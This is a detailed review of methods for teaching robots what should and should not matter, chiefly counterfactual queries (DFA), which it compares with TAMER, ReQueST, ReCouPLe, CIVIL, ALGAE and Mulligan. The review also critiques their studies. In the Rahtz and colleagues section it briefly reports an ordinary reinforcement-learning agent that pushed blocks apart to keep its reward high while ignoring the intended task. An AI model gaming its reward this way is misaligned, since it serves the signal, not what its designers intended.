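Peng and colleagues saved time by checking whether an object's presence affects the policy before trying different shapes and colours for it. They say the search had "privileged access to object ordering", which probably means it was given the order in which to check the objects. A program in someone's home would not have this information. They suggest that a future version could learn from earlier tasks which concepts are likely to cause failures.

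### What the answer changes

If the user calls the concept irrelevant, the program copies the demonstration for each of the concept's values, editing the images at every step but keeping the user's actions. In VIMA, one answer about colour turns one demonstration into 81. The aim is to "demonstrate with just one mug," as Peng says in *A faster way to teach a robot*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science.

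If the user says the concept is relevant, the program makes no copies and fine-tunes the policy on the single demonstration. It does the same when the search finds no match, so the answer "relevant" adds nothing to the training data.

Suppose a policy has learned to go to red goals, and the user wants it to go only to yellow ones. The demonstration shows the robot going to one yellow goal in one place. This leaves a serious gap, because nothing in the new training data discourages the robot from going to a red goal next time, and the program doesn't ask the user what it should do there. If the robot fails again, the user gives another demonstration and the process starts over. In Peng and colleagues' algorithm as written, each round also starts a new dataset, so earlier demonstrations drop out of training.

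The user can't give a partial answer either. Someone who would accept a blue or green goal but not a red one has to choose between accepting one colour and accepting them all, a limitation that Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the same movements are wrong

Copying a demonstration is correct only if the robot really should move in the same way each time. *RoboAug* (2026), a method that edits robots' training images, expresses the condition as

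π\*(x_task, x_scene) = π\*(x_task, x′_scene),

where π\* is the ideal policy, x_task is the part of the observation that matters and x_scene is the rest. Changing the rest must leave the ideal action unchanged. *RoboAug* considers only changes that meet this condition, so someone still has to decide which changes those are.

A change of material should often matter. A glass mug may need a gentler grip than a ceramic one, and a paper cup a gentler grip still. DFA's search offers some protection against ignoring such differences. If the owner demonstrates a gentle grip, the actions include grip force and the tolerance is small, the policy's firmer grip on the ceramic mug won't match the demonstration. The program will then reject the ceramic mug and won't ask about the material.

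But the protection is incomplete. In VIMA, the actions specify only the position and angle at which the arm picks up and puts down an object, so two movements can match even if they would need different grips. The search also compares the glass mug with only one other material, while the copied demonstrations cover all of them. A firm grip may suit both glass and ceramic but crush the paper cup. The edited images won't show this damage, because the cup appears intact at every step of the copied demonstration.

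The question is also ambiguous. An owner may say that the material should not matter because they want the mug whatever it's made of. The program treats this answer as an instruction to use the same movements for every material. Peng and colleagues specify in their example that the glass mug is similar in size and shape to the ceramic ones, but the algorithm doesn't check such conditions. It would be safer to ask separately whether the robot should fetch a paper cup and whether it should pick the cup up in the same way.

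*RoCoDA* (2024) varies only those parts of the scene that have no causal effect on the actions. This helps if the program already has that information, but DFA asks the user because the program lacks it. A program could also test each copied movement in a simulator and discard the ones that fail, provided that the simulator gives every material the right weight and strength.

### What people could identify

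Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three simulated domains. In 2D Navigation, an agent moves across a small picture to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In VIMA, a robot arm puts one object on another. The first two domains have only four colours for most objects and no choice of shapes.

After training a policy in each domain, the researchers changed the scene in one of three ways and assigned a task that determined whether the change should matter:

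| Change after training | Should not matter | Should matter |
|---|---|---|
| An object has a new colour or shape | The task is to go to any goal | The task is to go to the yellow goal |
| A new object appears | It is out of the way | It is in the way |
| Something outside the list of concepts changes, such as the goal's position | Not tested | Always |

In a pilot study, five people each tried to identify the relevant concepts in five VIMA tasks without seeing any counterfactuals. None of them did better than chance. Two people listed too many concepts. For example, when the robot's task was to put a flower on a pan, they included the flower's colour because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they listed the pan's colour but not its shape, because they didn't imagine that something other than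 a pan could be in its place.

The pilot shows that people have trouble writing a complete list of what matters. With DFA, they only have to answer a question about a single concept that the program has already found. The pilot is therefore a good reason to ask about particular changes, but it doesn't show that people need a counterfactual demonstration to answer.

In the main study, 20 people each worked through 12 tasks, giving 240 responses. Only about a tenth of the participants had worked with machine learning. For each task, they watched the policy fail, named the concept they thought had caused the failure and said whether it should matter. With counterfactual demonstrations, people identified the concept significantly more often in all three domains (p < 0.001). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most concepts to choose from.

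This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the counterfactual scene differs from the original only in the concept that people have to name, so they only have to spot the difference. In a third of the tasks, the change was outside the list of concepts and there was no counterfactual to show, which was a clue that the right answer was "none". The person's diagnosis isn't needed either, because the program has already found the concept and could tell the owner that the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug.

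The study's design is also unclear. Peng and colleagues call it between-subject, which would mean that some people saw counterfactuals and others didn't. But they describe people answering without a counterfactual first, and "next" seeing one and answering the same questions again. If everyone answered twice, some of the improvement could come from having a second try. The total of 240 responses fits both designs, because 20 people could have answered once about each of 12 tasks, or twice if the researchers counted each pair of answers as one response.

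Under either design, the chi-squared significance test treats answers as independent, although each person gave at least 12, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The effect is probably real, given how much help the counterfactual provides, but its size is weak evidence of how well people would diagnose a robot at home.

### One wrong answer in five

The answers about relevance matter more for teaching, because the program can't work these out alone. When the concept should have mattered, people correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. For example, if the task was to go to the blue object, they said that a run to a red one was not what they wanted. Their answers were significantly different in tasks where the concept was irrelevant, so they weren't just giving the same answer every time. Peng and colleagues don't report how often people were right in those tasks.

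In the MIT article, Peng says that humans are "so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning". An error rate of 21% doesn't fit that description well, especially since the researchers had told people the task. A real owner would answer from their own wishes instead of an assigned instruction, which might make the question easier, or harder if they hadn't thought about it before. The 79% is also imprecise, because it rests on at most 80 answers if the researchers split the tasks evenly. The true rate could easily be 70% or 88%.

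Mistakes of this kind do a lot of damage in DFA. If a robot's owner wrongly calls an object's colour irrelevant in VIMA, the program adds 80 demonstrations that teach the robot to treat every colour alike, whereas a classifier's teacher who wrongly rejects a counterfactual adds only one mislabelled picture. The program could reduce the damage by first showing the owner two or three of the new demonstrations, such as the robot going to a green object, and asking whether they look right.

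### Fine-tuning with simulated answers

Peng and colleagues then tested whether better diagnoses lead to better policies. They used only tasks in which the changed concept was irrelevant, and ran each fine-tuned policy on 10 new tasks. The four conditions differed in which concepts the program varied when it copied the demonstration:

| Condition | Concepts varied in the copies |
|---|---|
| No human feedback | Random ones from the whole list |
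| People without counterfactuals | The right one as often as people had identified it, otherwise random ones |
| People with counterfactuals | The same, but with these people's higher accuracy |
| Perfect feedback | Always the right one |

The more accurate the feedback, the more efficiently the policy learned. But this largely follows from the way the test works. No policy learned from an actual participant's answers, because the researchers used only the accuracy rates. If people are right with probability p, the expected performance is roughly

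p × (performance with perfect feedback) + (1 − p) × (performance with random copies).

If perfect feedback is better than random copies, raising p must help. The test also replaces people's mistakes with random ones, but real mistakes may follow a pattern, such as blaming the coffee table whenever the robot hits it, and could do more harm.

The fine-tuning test lacks a more important comparison, with a program that never asks the user. The search has already found the concept that caused the failure, so a program could assume that this concept is irrelevant and make the copies. It should do about as well as a program with perfect feedback, because the assumption is true in every task tested. Asking the user is worthwhile only because some concepts are relevant in other tasks. The test therefore shows that varying the right concept helps, but not that asking the user does.

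The demonstrations were simulated too. They came from an oracle, a program that knows the right actions, so the study doesn't show how well the search works with a person's hesitant or clumsy movements, which might not match the policy's actions in any edited scene. The MIT article says that DFA took less of a person's time, but the participants gave no demonstrations, so that saving is inferred from the policies needing fewer of them.

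The study also compares counterfactuals only with the robot's behaviour, not with other explanations. *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, a forerunner of DFA, instead showed people a mask of the parts of the scene the policy was attending to. This helped them tell whether an agent had misunderstood the goal or didn't know how to reach it, again significantly better than watching its actions alone. Peng's (2023) master's-level account of the same research programme, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, relates DFA to these two kinds of error. Without a direct comparison, it's hard to say whether a counterfactual is useful enough to justify searching for one.

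### Parts of the idea on real robots

The 2023 MIT article described tests on real robots as the next step. No published study seems to have run all of DFA on a real robot since, but several have tested parts of the idea or replaced them with methods that need fewer resources.

Changing the real scene is one way to avoid image editing. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) generates counterfactuals for a small wheeled robot that measures distances with a laser. In one test, with a clear path and the goal straight ahead, the program looked for obstacles that would make the robot reverse. The researchers then placed a cardboard box like the obstacle in one counterfactual and recorded what the real robot did. Its turning commands were noisy, which they attribute to differences between the real world and the simulation used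 in training.

In another test, the robot was reversing, and according to a counterfactual, it would drive forward if there were more obstacles in front of it. The researchers remark that this doesn't seem logical. This counterfactual would be useful in a query because a person needs no expertise to say that extra obstacles shouldn't make a robot drive forward. The owner of the glass mug could make a similar check by replacing it with a ceramic mug.

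In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) come closer to DFA's exchange with the user, and they call DFA the closest earlier work of its kind. Their method, ASQ, learns a reward function from demonstrations and looks for features whose importance the demonstrations leave unclear. Suppose someone carries a mug past a laptop three times, tilting the mug by 2, 3 and 2 degrees and passing the laptop at 12, 35 and 50 cm. The steady tilt suggests the person cares about keeping the mug upright. The varying distance could mean they don't care about the laptop, or only that they weren't paying attention to it.

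ASQ compares the variance of each feature with the variance in simulated demonstrations, some of which account for the feature and some of which ignore it. It then names the feature it's unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives more weight to what they show about the named feature and less to what they show about the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

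Twelve people tested the request on a real robot arm carrying a mug. They knew the arm should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from people and electronics. After one of three kinds of request, they guided the arm by hand three times for each task. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst movement to the best.

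| Before demonstrating, people received | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No further information | −0.018 |
| A run showing what the robot had learned | −0.016 |
| A sentence naming the unclear feature | +0.021 |

Only the sentence led to an improvement, and it was small. After watching the robot, people often emphasised the wrong feature, which supports DFA's premise that behaviour alone doesn't show people what the problem is. But a sentence was enough to direct their attention, without an edited scene or a counterfactual.

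The improvement also depended on the weighting. When Merker and colleagues gave all demonstrations equal weight, the sentence led to a change of −0.017, about the same as the other requests. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The sentence did change how people demonstrated, but its main benefit may have been to indicate to the program which feature they were attending to. People didn't find it less work, and five preferred the sentence while five preferred watching the robot. One participant said it felt easier to slightly correct a path the robot had already shown.

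*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) reports better results from showing people what a robot had learned. In a navigation task, this improved people's understanding, their teaching, and the robot's eventual performance. The choice of examples may explain the difference, since that system chose examples to suit the user's teaching, while Merker and colleagues' robot showed a single run.

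The sentence in the Franka arm study always named the right feature, and the participants already knew it mattered. In ASQ's simulations, a language model first removed features it judged irrelevant, so the robot never asked about them. Merker and colleagues suggest a later version could name a feature and ask whether it matters before requesting demonstrations. This would be the same question DFA asks, but without the picture, and they haven't tested it.

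DFA can only ask the user about concepts on a fixed list. If the robot failed because the mug was heavy and weight isn't on the list, the search can't find the cause. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this kind of fault. When a robot can't explain a person's corrections, it may have learned a feature badly or may lack the feature altogether. In the first case the method creates varied training data, as DFA does, and in the second it asks the person for new data about the missing feature. The tests used a simulated arm.

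### Letting a language model answer first

Peng's later work with other colleagues mostly asks the user less and relies more on language models. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used the same 29 shapes and 81 colours in VIMA. Their method, LGA, has GPT-4 decide which shapes and colours matter for an instruction. For "something that can hold water", it might keep pans, bowls and containers. LGA then hides everything else from the policy so it can't rely on irrelevant objects.

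LGA matched the performance of lists that people had written, in a fraction of the time. But three of the researchers defined the right answers for the test tasks, so the comparison shows how well GPT-4 agrees with a common-sense reading of an instruction, not whether it could distinguish an owner who regards the glass object as a mug from one who regards it as a cup.

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (PLGA; Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) infers a user's preferences from differences in their behaviour. If someone carries a can straight over a shirt on the floor but walks around a drill, the instruction to throw away the can doesn't explain the difference. PLGA gives GPT-4 descriptions of both scenes and asks what preference could explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics. GPT-4 assigns a probability to each possible preference. If the entropy of these probabilities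 is above 1, meaning several preferences seem about equally likely, PLGA asks the user.

In simulation, PLGA tended to do better than LGA and ordinary imitation learning in nine scenarios with common preferences, but the difference was significant in only four. Twelve people also described personal preferences, such as a favourite food, which the language model couldn't be expected to infer. Policies trained with these descriptions did better than those trained on preferences the model inferred. The participants found describing a preference much less frustrating than editing a list of features.

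The researchers also demonstrated PLGA on a real Spot robot, which has four legs and an arm. After training on demonstrations with the drill and the shirt, it avoided a laptop and walked over a pair of trousers, neither of which appeared in its training. Most of its failures occurred because the vision system couldn't describe an object correctly. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled test, and the robot inferred the preference without asking anyone. Still, it shows that a reason such as "avoid electronics" can apply to objects that a list of colours and shapes would not group together.

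*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, which keeps DFA's comparison between the robot's behaviour and the user's demonstration but has a language model make it. GPT-4o names a feature that could explain the difference, such as the height of a watering can above a plant, and writes code to measure it. ALGAE then learns a new reward function and repeats the process if the robot's behaviour still differs from the demonstration. In simulation, it used the true features to decide when to stop, but a robot in a home wouldn't know them. Peng and colleagues say the ideal check would be to ask the user whether the robot is now doing the right thing.

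DFA's copying step also appears outside robotics. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred and which features had mattered. The program treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant. If someone prefers a mushroom with the values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, the program swaps the second values and adds the example that (0, 2) is better than (10, 1). Learning from this kind of feedback took fewer comparisons than learning from preferences alone.

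This saves the user from answering a separate question about every feature, but it assumes that any feature they don't mention doesn't matter. Three of the five people in DFA's pilot left out concepts that mattered because they hadn't imagined them changing. Someone who asks for an object to go on the blue pan, and says only that the colour matters, would teach the program that a blue bowl is just as good.

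## Other ways for a person to say what should matter

With a counterfactual query, the program produces the counterfactual and the person only answers a question about it. With other methods, the person may have to do more, such as think up the counterfactual, rate imagined behaviour, give a reason or do the task again. But someone who supplies the information can also mention things that aren't on a program's list of concepts, such as the weight of a mug.

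### When the person supplies the counterfactual

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, trains an agent purely on a person's approval and disapproval. After the agent takes an action a in a state s, the person can give feedback of +1 or −1. The agent learns a function H(s, a) that predicts this feedback, and always takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't plan ahead, because TAMER assumes the person has already considered the action's later consequences.

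Feedback of −1 shows that an action was wrong, but not what would have been right. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, let the person add a counterfactual after negative feedback. In an action counterfactual, the person names another action that would have been better in the same state. In a state counterfactual, the person names another state in which the same action would have been right. If a robot grips a glass mug too firmly, its owner could say that it should have gripped more gently, or that the firm grip would have been right for a ceramic mug.

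Both statements describe what the owner would have approved of, whereas a counterfactual explanation shows what the policy would have done in a different situation. No program has to search for the owner's statements or check their validity, but they don't explain why the robot made the mistake.

Let s′ and a′ be the state and action in the counterfactual, one of which is the same as in the original, and let f′ be the feedback they would have received. Training minimises

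L = (H(s, a) − f)² + (H(s′, a′) − f′)² + max(0, cos(E(s, a), E(s′, a′))),

where E is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The cosine is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the last term pushes the network to represent the good case and the bad case differently. Suppose H predicts 0.4 for the firm grip and −0.2 for the gentle one, and the cosine is 0.8. If the owner rejects the firm grip and recommends the gentle one, the loss is 1.4² + 1.2² + 0.8 = 4.2. Ordinary TAMER would use only the first term, 1.96, and get no direct information about the gentle grip.

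Karalus and Lindner tested this in CartPole, in the moon-landing game LunarLander and in MiniGrid, with the goal in a random place each time. They measured the optimality gap, which is 0 for an agent that performs perfectly throughout training and about 1 for one that acts at random. Agents that received counterfactuals generally learned faster, mainly early in training, and the advantage shrank as all the agents approached the maximum score. Action counterfactuals helped more than state counterfactuals, which worked poorly in some environments.

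The results were similar when the teacher gave feedback less often. When some of the feedback was random, action counterfactuals still helped, but agents with state counterfactuals struggled to match ordinary TAMER. One reason is that there are far more states than actions, so a random state is much less likely to be useful than a random action. Karalus and Lindner nevertheless conclude that counterfactuals speed up learning in every condition, which is too strong a claim for state counterfactuals.

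They suggest that action counterfactuals work better because the agent can already reach the original state and can use the better action next time. DFA similarly doesn't give the robot a better action when a user calls a concept relevant. For example, a robot that has learned to grip a ceramic mug firmly still hasn't learned how to hold a glass one.

The teacher in all these experiments was a program. Karalus and Lindner first trained an expert agent for each environment, then used it to rate the learner's actions and supply the counterfactuals. An action counterfactual from an expert is a one-step demonstration, so we should expect it to help. A more informative test would compare it with other ways of using the expert's choices, such as advice before each action, but the researchers decided against this.

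The researchers checked whether any extra example would help as much by testing correct examples unrelated to the current situation. These were less useful than counterfactuals, but the researchers switched off the cosine term for the unrelated examples, which may explain part of the difference.

It's also unclear how a person would supply a counterfactual state. Karalus and Lindner suggest dragging objects around on a screen, or describing the change in words for another program to interpret. They didn't measure how much mental effort this takes, and it could easily take more than answering yes or no about a picture.

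### Rating behaviour that the agent has only imagined

A TAMER agent has to make a mistake before anyone can correct it, and a robot's mistakes can be expensive. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the person rate imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, works in five steps:

1. An agent explores at random, and a generative model learns from the recordings which states occur and what follows each action.
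2. A program uses this model to make up trajectories.
3. The person labels each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the program converts their average prediction into a reward.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied. The agent then plans its actions using the generative model and the learned reward.

In step 2, the program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

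J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a label would be, p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is under the generative model, and λ sets the weight of realism. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn:

| J favours trajectories with | What the labels are for |
|---|---|
| The most disagreement between the networks | Settling cases the networks are unsure about |
| The highest predicted reward | Finding behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good |
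| The lowest predicted reward | Checking that the networks recognise danger |
| The greatest distance from earlier trajectories | Adding variety |

The likelihood term plays the same role as plausibility in counterfactual explanations. The formula has no proximity term because there is no original to stay close to. The person judges one invented episode without comparing it to another, so the label records how good the behaviour is but doesn't single out any particular feature.

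Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users who knew the true rewards. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. ReQueST's networks learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two simpler methods used labels only from real trajectories, which rarely came near the trap. Their networks recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

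The labels also corrected the networks' mistake about the goal before the agent could act on it. In the first demonstrations, the reward rose as the agent moved up and to the right, so the networks predicted even higher reward past the goal. When the program searched for trajectories with the highest predicted reward, it produced positions in the top right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral.

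These conditions were very favourable to ReQueST. Each query in this task was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, with λ set to 0, so ReQueST could generate queries about the trap without finding a route to it. In a second test, on handwritten digits, the other methods could query only the digits 5 to 9, while ReQueST's generative model had been trained on all ten, and the test used 0 to 4. When training and test conditions were the same in these two tasks, ReQueST did no better than labelling real examples, and sometimes did worse.

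ReQueST did outperform the other methods in a car-racing video game without any such difference, because the other methods' trajectories rarely showed the car leaving the road. In this game, ReQueST worked best when every step had to follow from the one before according to the generative model. With less realism, the trajectories became incomprehensible. Tests with simulated users can't show how unrealistic a trajectory can be before people can no longer label it, since simulated users know the right label however strange the picture looks.

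A follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), used real people to train an agent to find three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. Twenty contractors, told to avoid danger, first explored the arena for eight hours each, and the generative model learned from their recordings. Contractors then rated 700 imagined clips, drawing a curve for each with the mouse to show how good the situation was from moment to moment.

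The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Overall, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and contractors' mistakes caused all of its falls during training. In a second arena, the reward signal depended on the distance between two blocks. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward high and ignored the apples, while ReQueST produced an agent that collected them.

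The type of feedback made a big difference. With the original labels of good, neutral and unsafe, the agent ate barely one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed the agent eating an apple. Contractors based the curves on the distance to the nearest apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand next to an apple forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore programmed a bonus for eating one. As they say, the data came entirely from contractors, but the reward also included this programmed bonus.

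All this took 160 hours of exploration and 10 hours of drawing. The drawing figure may be too low, since 700 curves at the reported 90 seconds each would take 17.5 hours. Drawing more than about 250 curves brought little improvement. The total is far more than the one demonstration and one answer that DFA needs, but DFA starts with a trained policy and a ready-made state editor, whereas ReQueST had to learn the arena and the task from scratch.

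ReQueST also depends on people recognising danger in time to mark it. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing goes wrong until the gripper opens. They suggest that the generative model could learn from dropped plastic cups instead. That would work only if the model predicted that porcelain cups fall as plastic ones do but are more likely to break.

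### Giving the reason for a choice

Many methods learn a reward function from people's choices between two trajectories. Choosing is easier than rating, but a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. Suppose a robot has to pick up a box big enough for a child's toys, and in every comparison the big box is red and the small one is blue. The learned reward could depend on colour alone. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a written reason to each choice, such as "the box is larger".

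Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the space where a network represents trajectories. It then splits each trajectory's reward into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. With invented numbers, the two boxes might look like this:

| Trajectory | Reward along the reason (size) | Remaining reward (colour) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the big red box | 2 | 3 | 5 |
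| Picks up the small blue box | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary training applies the standard formula for the probability that someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), to the totals. This gives 95% here, so training would hardly change the network, even though two-thirds of the difference comes from colour. ReCouPLe applies the formula only to the part along the reason, which gives 73%, so the network still has to learn more about size. A second loss penalises the squared difference in the remaining part, (3 − 1)² = 4. A third loss limits how much of the total can come from the reason, because the network could otherwise put everything there, including colour.

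Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with a large and a small cube. They always made the large cube red in the picking task and blue in the placing and pushing tasks, then swapped the colours for the test. The table gives the share of new comparisons in which the learned reward was higher for the large cube. The networks in the first two columns received a numerical description of the scene, and those in the last two received images.

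| Training | Picking | Placing | Picking, from images | Pushing, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 61.0% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Two tasks, reasons as an extra comparison | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| Two tasks, ReCouPLe | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |

The 16.7% is far below chance, so without reasons the network was mostly following colour. The third row is an adaptation of Pragmatic Feature Preferences, the method that asked people which features of a mushroom had mattered. It changed accuracy little for the networks that received numerical descriptions. For those that received images, it raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points, but ReCouPLe raised it by 31 to 54, so the benefit of a reason also depends on how a program uses it.

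People might not have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe still scored 78.3% on picking. Varying the wording of the reasons didn't reduce accuracy, which rose to 86.7% with 16 phrasings.

However, a program made all the choices and wrote all the reasons. In the cube tasks, the reason was always true and only repeated part of the instruction to handle "the larger cube". Real reasons are often incomplete, but the loss on the remaining reward assumes that nothing else affected the choice. Hwang and colleagues also tried a looser version, which only requires the stated reason to account for more of the difference than everything else does. In two tasks with several possible reasons and a misleading background colour, it scored 79.3% and 90.0%, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict version.

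*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) tested such questions with people. Participants chose between two ways for a car to drive, then said which feature had mattered. The program learned their preferences better in the same number of rounds, and participants were willing to answer the extra question. But because each round included that extra question, the result doesn't show that the program learns more from a reason than from the additional comparisons someone could make in the same time.

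A person can also mark when something mattered. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) has the person choose between two trajectories and mark the steps that mattered most to the choice. This sped up learning, again with a simulated person. Marking steps would help to locate a failure, but an owner who marks the moment when the gripper closes on the mug hasn't said whether the problem was the material, the angle or the force.

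### Pointing things out during a demonstration

Demonstrations have the same weakness as choices. If a cup always stands beside a bowl, the robot may learn to reach for the cup or for the place next to the bowl, and more demonstrations like these won't show which is right. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people attach small printed markers to the objects that matter and name important objects aloud while they guide the robot.

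A program finds these objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. The policy then learns the demonstrated movements from the masked images, and part of its internal code has to match the markers' positions. A second network learns to produce the same code from the unmasked images, so the robot needs no markers or instructions after training.

The user study is unusual because it gave both methods the same amount of people's time. Ten people taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine that could stand in different places. They had five minutes to give ordinary demonstrations and five minutes to use markers and speech, including the time needed to attach the markers. They gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations and about 9 with markers and speech.

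Dai and colleagues pooled the demonstrations and trained policies on about seven minutes' worth from each pool. The policies trained with markers and speech succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for ordinary demonstrations. Each figure comes from nine arrangements of the objects and three training runs, so it is imprecise, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the demonstrations were pooled, the study doesn't show how well any one person could teach the robot. Eight of the ten participants had also worked with robots before.

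Participants rated the markers and speech as intuitive and easy to combine with demonstrating. The researchers had predicted that people would find this as easy as demonstrating alone, but they compared the ratings only with the midpoint of the scale, which does not test that prediction.

A marker singles out a whole object rather than one of its properties. An owner who puts a marker on the glass mug tells the robot to attend to the mug, but the masked image still shows its colour, shape and material, so the policy can still treat glass differently from ceramic. A counterfactual query addresses this kind of mistake, while markers are better for clutter that the robot should ignore. People also have to place markers before they know what will go wrong, and in DFA's pilot study participants were poor at listing everything that mattered.

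### Letting a language model suggest the reason

ALGAE, described in the previous section, has a language model compare the person's demonstration with the robot's attempt and name a feature that could explain the difference. Peng and colleagues used a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee to test how much this comparison helps. They hid one preference from the program and then moved the destination. The table shows the quality of the resulting movements, where 1 is the best possible and random movements score 0.36 to 0.39.

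| Hidden preference | ALGAE | Model lists features without the comparison | Model also sets the weights | No named features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Stay close to the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Stay away from the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Without the comparison, the language model tended to list many irrelevant features, and the learned reward depended on them. Seeing a good attempt next to a bad one therefore seems to help a language model for much the same reason it helps people. Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE did better on every feature, but it didn't in the last row. Some of the other differences are also uncertain because each figure comes from three runs.

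They also tried ALGAE on a real Spot robot, with three demonstrations for each of three tasks. In one task, the robot had to carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. ALGAE did better than the version in which the language model chose everything itself, and the gap was wider than in simulation because real rooms contain more irrelevant objects. The person only has to give the demonstrations. But the method works only when the reasons the language model treats as sensible match the user's, so it may fail for people with unusual wishes, who most need to be asked.

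### Doing the task again from the same start

The simplest response to a failure is to restore the scene and show the robot how to do the task. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this a counterfactual demonstration. A person acts in the original scene, so the demonstration shows what the robot should have done with the glass mug. DFA uses the term differently, for a run in which the policy acts in a changed scene to show what the robot would have done with a ceramic mug.

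Mulligan is a method for choosing which starting positions an operator should spend time on. In one example, a policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the possible starting positions. After each round of testing, the program therefore selects some of the positions where the policy failed, then adds others far from any it has tried. The operator sets up the objects to match each selected position, watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong.

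When an operator takes over from the robot, the correction may teach the wrong lesson. If the robot drops an object while carrying it, the correction shows how to pick the object up again, but not how to avoid dropping it. In such cases the operator finishes the correction, returns the objects to where they were and demonstrates the whole task.

Ankile and colleagues tested the effect of these demonstrations on two real tasks, with the same number of episodes whether or not the operator recorded any:

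| Task and round | With counterfactual demonstrations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a pen into a holder, round 1 | 38% | 14% |
| Insert a pen into a holder, round 2 | 47% | 48% |
| Place a nut on a peg, round 1 | 34% | 28% |
| Place a nut on a peg, round 2 | 54% | 40% |

Most of these figures rest on about 50 trials, so only the first difference is clearly too large to be chance. By the third round, the two versions did about equally well on the nut too. The demonstrations seem to help most at the beginning, when the policy's mistakes are too big for a correction to show the right behaviour. They also take more effort than the same number of ordinary episodes, because the operator works throughout a demonstration but may only watch for most of an ordinary episode.

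The complete method, which also includes a network that learns from failures to choose between possible movements, outperformed a standard method by 10 to 34 percentage points across three real-robot tasks. This is much stronger evidence from real robots than exists for counterfactual queries. The method used 100 initial demonstrations and 50 to 100 supervised episodes in each round.

If the owner of the household robot gives a new demonstration with the glass mug, nobody has to edit an image or guess why the robot failed. The demonstration also shows the right grip, which an answer about relevance does not. But it contains no information about paper cups or blue glasses, so the owner may have to give another demonstration for each.

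### What each method costs the person

None of these studies compares its method with counterfactual queries at equal human effort. They differ too much in their tasks and starting points for their results to be compared directly, and two of them had no human teachers at all:

| Study | What the person supplies | Effort in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| DFA | One demonstration and one answer per failure | A program gave the demonstrations; 20 people answered questions |
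| Karalus and Lindner | Approval or disapproval, with a better action or a suitable state | None; a program gave the feedback |
| Rahtz and colleagues | Safe exploration and curves for imagined clips | 170 hours, as reported |
| Hwang and colleagues | Choices between trajectories, with reasons | None; a program made about 1,000 choices per cube task |
| Dai and colleagues | Demonstrations, markers and spoken hints | 5 minutes per person |
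| Ankile and colleagues | Demonstrations and corrections from chosen starting positions | 50 to 100 episodes per round |

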